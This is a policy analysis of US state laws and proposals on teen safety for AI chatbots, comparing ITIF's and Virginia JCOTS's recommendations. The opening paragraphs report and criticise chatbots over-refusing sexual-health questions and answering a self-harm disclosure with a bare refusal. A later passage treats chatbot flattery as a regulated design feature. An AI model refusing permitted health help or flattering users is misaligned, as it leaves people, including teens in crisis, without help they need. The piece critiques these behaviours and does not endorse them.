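Restrictions can block too much. Some young people ask chatbots about sexual health, and a cautious company might treat answering a question about contraception as "facilitating" sexual conduct. Legislators could reduce this risk by explicitly allowing health information in the law. Testers should also count a refused health question as a failure, so that a chatbot can't earn a good safety score by refusing everything.

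Refusal is most dangerous in a crisis. A teenager who writes that she wants to hurt herself and gets only "I can't discuss that" may not go on to tell a person. Rules should therefore require a kind reply that directs her to help, as well as forbid a harmful one. New York's wording complicates this, because "I'm sorry you're going through this" could suggest that the chatbot has emotions. A chatbot can avoid the problem by saying "That sounds very hard" instead.

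A teen mode may also reassure parents more than it should. JCOTS notes that Common Sense Media rated the products of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" despite their voluntary safeguards. A parent who reads "made for teens" on a sign-up page is unlikely to look up that rating. Companies could publish the share of crisis tests their chatbot fails next to its advertisements. This wouldn't stop parents from being too reassured, but it would give them a figure to consider.

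Small sites will ignore some of these rules. One Virginia bill would have applied only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, exempting OpenCharacter, which has 100,000 users and offers unfiltered models. New York's text has no minimum size, but a state attorney general with few staff will probably pursue the largest companies first. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Levy. Starting with the largest companies is reasonable because most teenagers use a few large products, but it doesn't help those who leave to find what these products have removed.

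First Amendment challenges could decide whether the strictest laws survive. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and JCOTS points out that the amendment also protects a right to listen. Parsons expects challenges if states pass more restrictive AI laws. States have more freedom to keep sexual material from minors, and requiring a notice that a chatbot is software restricts very little. New York's bans on opinions and flattery are more open to challenge because they define a design feature by the words it produces and apply to adults who haven't proved their age. Such an adult could argue that the state is making her identify herself before she can hear a chatbot's opinion of the governor.

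### Two sets of recommendations

Ambrose and JCOTS both published advice to lawmakers in August 2026, and they disagree on most of the choices above.

| | Ambrose, for ITIF | JCOTS, for Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Parents, through controls and an optional child setting on the device | The law sets strict defaults for minors' accounts, which parents can loosen |
| Products covered | Clear definitions with exemptions | All chatbots, with exemptions for those that show they are safe or limit long use or memory |
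| Flattery | Don't make it a scapegoat | Limited by default |
| Time | No legal limits | A reminder every two hours, for adults too |
| Romantic and sexual features | No general content restrictions, but apps block age-restricted material for users flagged as children | Off by default for everyone, and barred by default on minors' accounts |
| Suicidal conversations | Address them | Require crisis protocols for all users |
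| Oversight | Industry best practice and more research | Risk assessments, incident reports and a review after a year |

Ambrose and JCOTS agree that chatbots need to handle suicidal conversations properly, that parents should have usable controls and that AI offering professional services needs rules. They disagree mainly about what happens when a parent does nothing. The child would get the ordinary product under Ambrose's plan and the restricted one under JCOTS's. JCOTS has the better argument here, because many parents don't know their child uses a chatbot.

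Ambrose's approach better suits a family that has thought about the question. Under it, a parent could let a 16-year-old write romantic fiction with a chatbot. JCOTS would also permit this once the parent changed the setting, but New York's law has no exception for parental consent.

Ambrose's caution fits the evidence on time limits, since nobody has shown that interruptions reduce harm, but it doesn't fit the evidence on flattery, given the experiment with 3,000 people. JCOTS concedes that lawmakers would be acting with "untested policy solutions", so it wants companies to report incidents and the state to review the results.

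From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to tell California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. If the number doubles, more teenagers may be in distress, the software may have become better at detecting it, or the company may have gained users. To interpret the change, the state would also need to know how many conversations the company handled and how many crises its chatbot missed in independent tests.
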